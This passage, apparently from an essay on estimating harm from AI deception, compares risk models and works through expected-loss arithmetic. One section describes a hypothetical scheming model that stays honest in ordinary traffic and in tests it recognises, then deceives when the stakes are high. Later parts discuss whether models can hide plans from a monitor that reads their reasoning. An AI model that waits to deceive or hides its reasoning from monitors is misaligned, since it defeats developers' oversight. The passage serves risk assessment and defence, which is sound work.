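Jackson and colleagues compare this method with one that starts from a limit on acceptable harm. California's law SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The second method estimates the chance of crossing the limit with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives a probability for each event given the events that lead to it.

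A $1 billion limit on losses distinguishes between the two models that average ten failures a year. If each failure costs $2 million, both have an expected annual loss of $20 million. The first would need more than 500 independent failures in one year to exceed the limit, which is practically impossible, while the second has a 1% chance every year of losing $2 billion. But a limit also leaves out harm that builds up in small amounts. Even the high estimate for false reports, $544 million per billion replies, is below $1 billion.

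Both methods can represent a shared fault as a common cause of several failures. But according to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their factors as independent, and the modellers rarely justify this. The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the model, because any two factors might be related. The four links in the event tree form six pairs, and ten factors would form 45.

Nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophes against past ones, the way insurers can check flood predictions. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and seeing whether they rank precautions in the same order. Two models might produce very different estimates of the total damage, yet both predict that backups would prevent more of it than a lower deception rate would. For ordinary false reports, developers could compare forecasts with actual losses, because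 losses occur often enough.

### A model that waits for high stakes

All these estimates assume that false reports in ordinary traffic are a fair guide to a model's deception. But a scheming model might not deceive in ordinary traffic at all. Small lies would gain it little and could expose it, so it would have good reason to be honest until a lie could achieve something important. It might also behave well in any test it recognised, a problem that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list among the weaknesses of current scheming tests. In that case, a low deception rate would not be reassuring, and the rate could fall even as the danger grew.

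A billion replies might include 100 in which a successful deception would cost $10 million each. A model that deceived in all 100 would cause $1 billion in harm, over 300 times the middle estimate for ordinary false reports. Yet it would raise the number of false reports by only 0.004%, far too little to notice in the overall rate.

This is a good argument against using the overall rate to rule out scheming, but the rate is still useful for estimating ordinary harm. Most deception seen so far looks mundane. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the job, and its monitor has never detected GPT-5.6 Sol acting on a broader misaligned plan. Scientific American notes that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage" if they have a broad enough goal and access to real systems. If a merely careless model misreported its work at the ordinary rate in those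 100 situations, and every false report caused the full loss, the expected cost would be about $2.6 million, nearly as much as all the ordinary losses in the middle case.

Developers should therefore count high-stakes situations separately, whether or not they expect scheming:

expected harm = ordinary harm + (high-stakes opportunities × chance of deception in each × loss from each)

A developer can count and reduce the sessions in which a model could delete backups, change who has access to a system, or report the results of safety tests. If tighter permissions cut these sessions from 100 to 10, the second term falls by 90%, provided the remaining sessions are no more dangerous and no more likely to lead to deception.

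The chance of deception in each is much harder to estimate. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring ordinary use, including AI companies' own use of their models, because models may now be capable enough for monitoring to be informative. Monitoring companies' own use could be especially informative, since a model that helps build or test its successor has unusual opportunities to cause harm.

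One way that could help decide between the two views is to compare tasks that are equally difficult and equally easy to check but differ in what the model could gain by deceiving. More deception when there was more to gain would support the worry about a model that waits, while the mundane explanation would look better if deception depended only on difficulty. The tasks must be equally easy to check because even a model without long-term plans might have learned in training to misreport work that graders couldn't verify.

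Developers could also audit the results of high-stakes sessions without relying on the model's account or its reasoning. If they audited 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no deception, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate in such sessions, assuming the audits missed nothing. If every billion replies included 100 such sessions, collecting 3,000 would take 30 billion replies.

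A third kind of evidence is whether models can hide a plan from a monitor that reads their reasoning. OpenAI tests how well models obey instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A monitor has a reasonable chance of seeing a plan to wait if this ability stays rare, but a clean record will be weaker evidence if it becomes common. A model might also be better or worse at hiding its own plans than at following a user's instructions about its reasoning.

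Trends in real incidents are harder to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, but only 1.7 times as many posts discussing scheming. Models may have become more willing to deceive, or people may have given agents more work in which deception was possible. Knowing how many tasks agents performed each month would help separate these explanations.

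None of this evidence could rule out the possibility that a model is waiting for a larger opportunity than any it has had. A developer that gives a model access to more important systems therefore can't assume that the model's earlier record still applies, and would need to audit the new work from the start.
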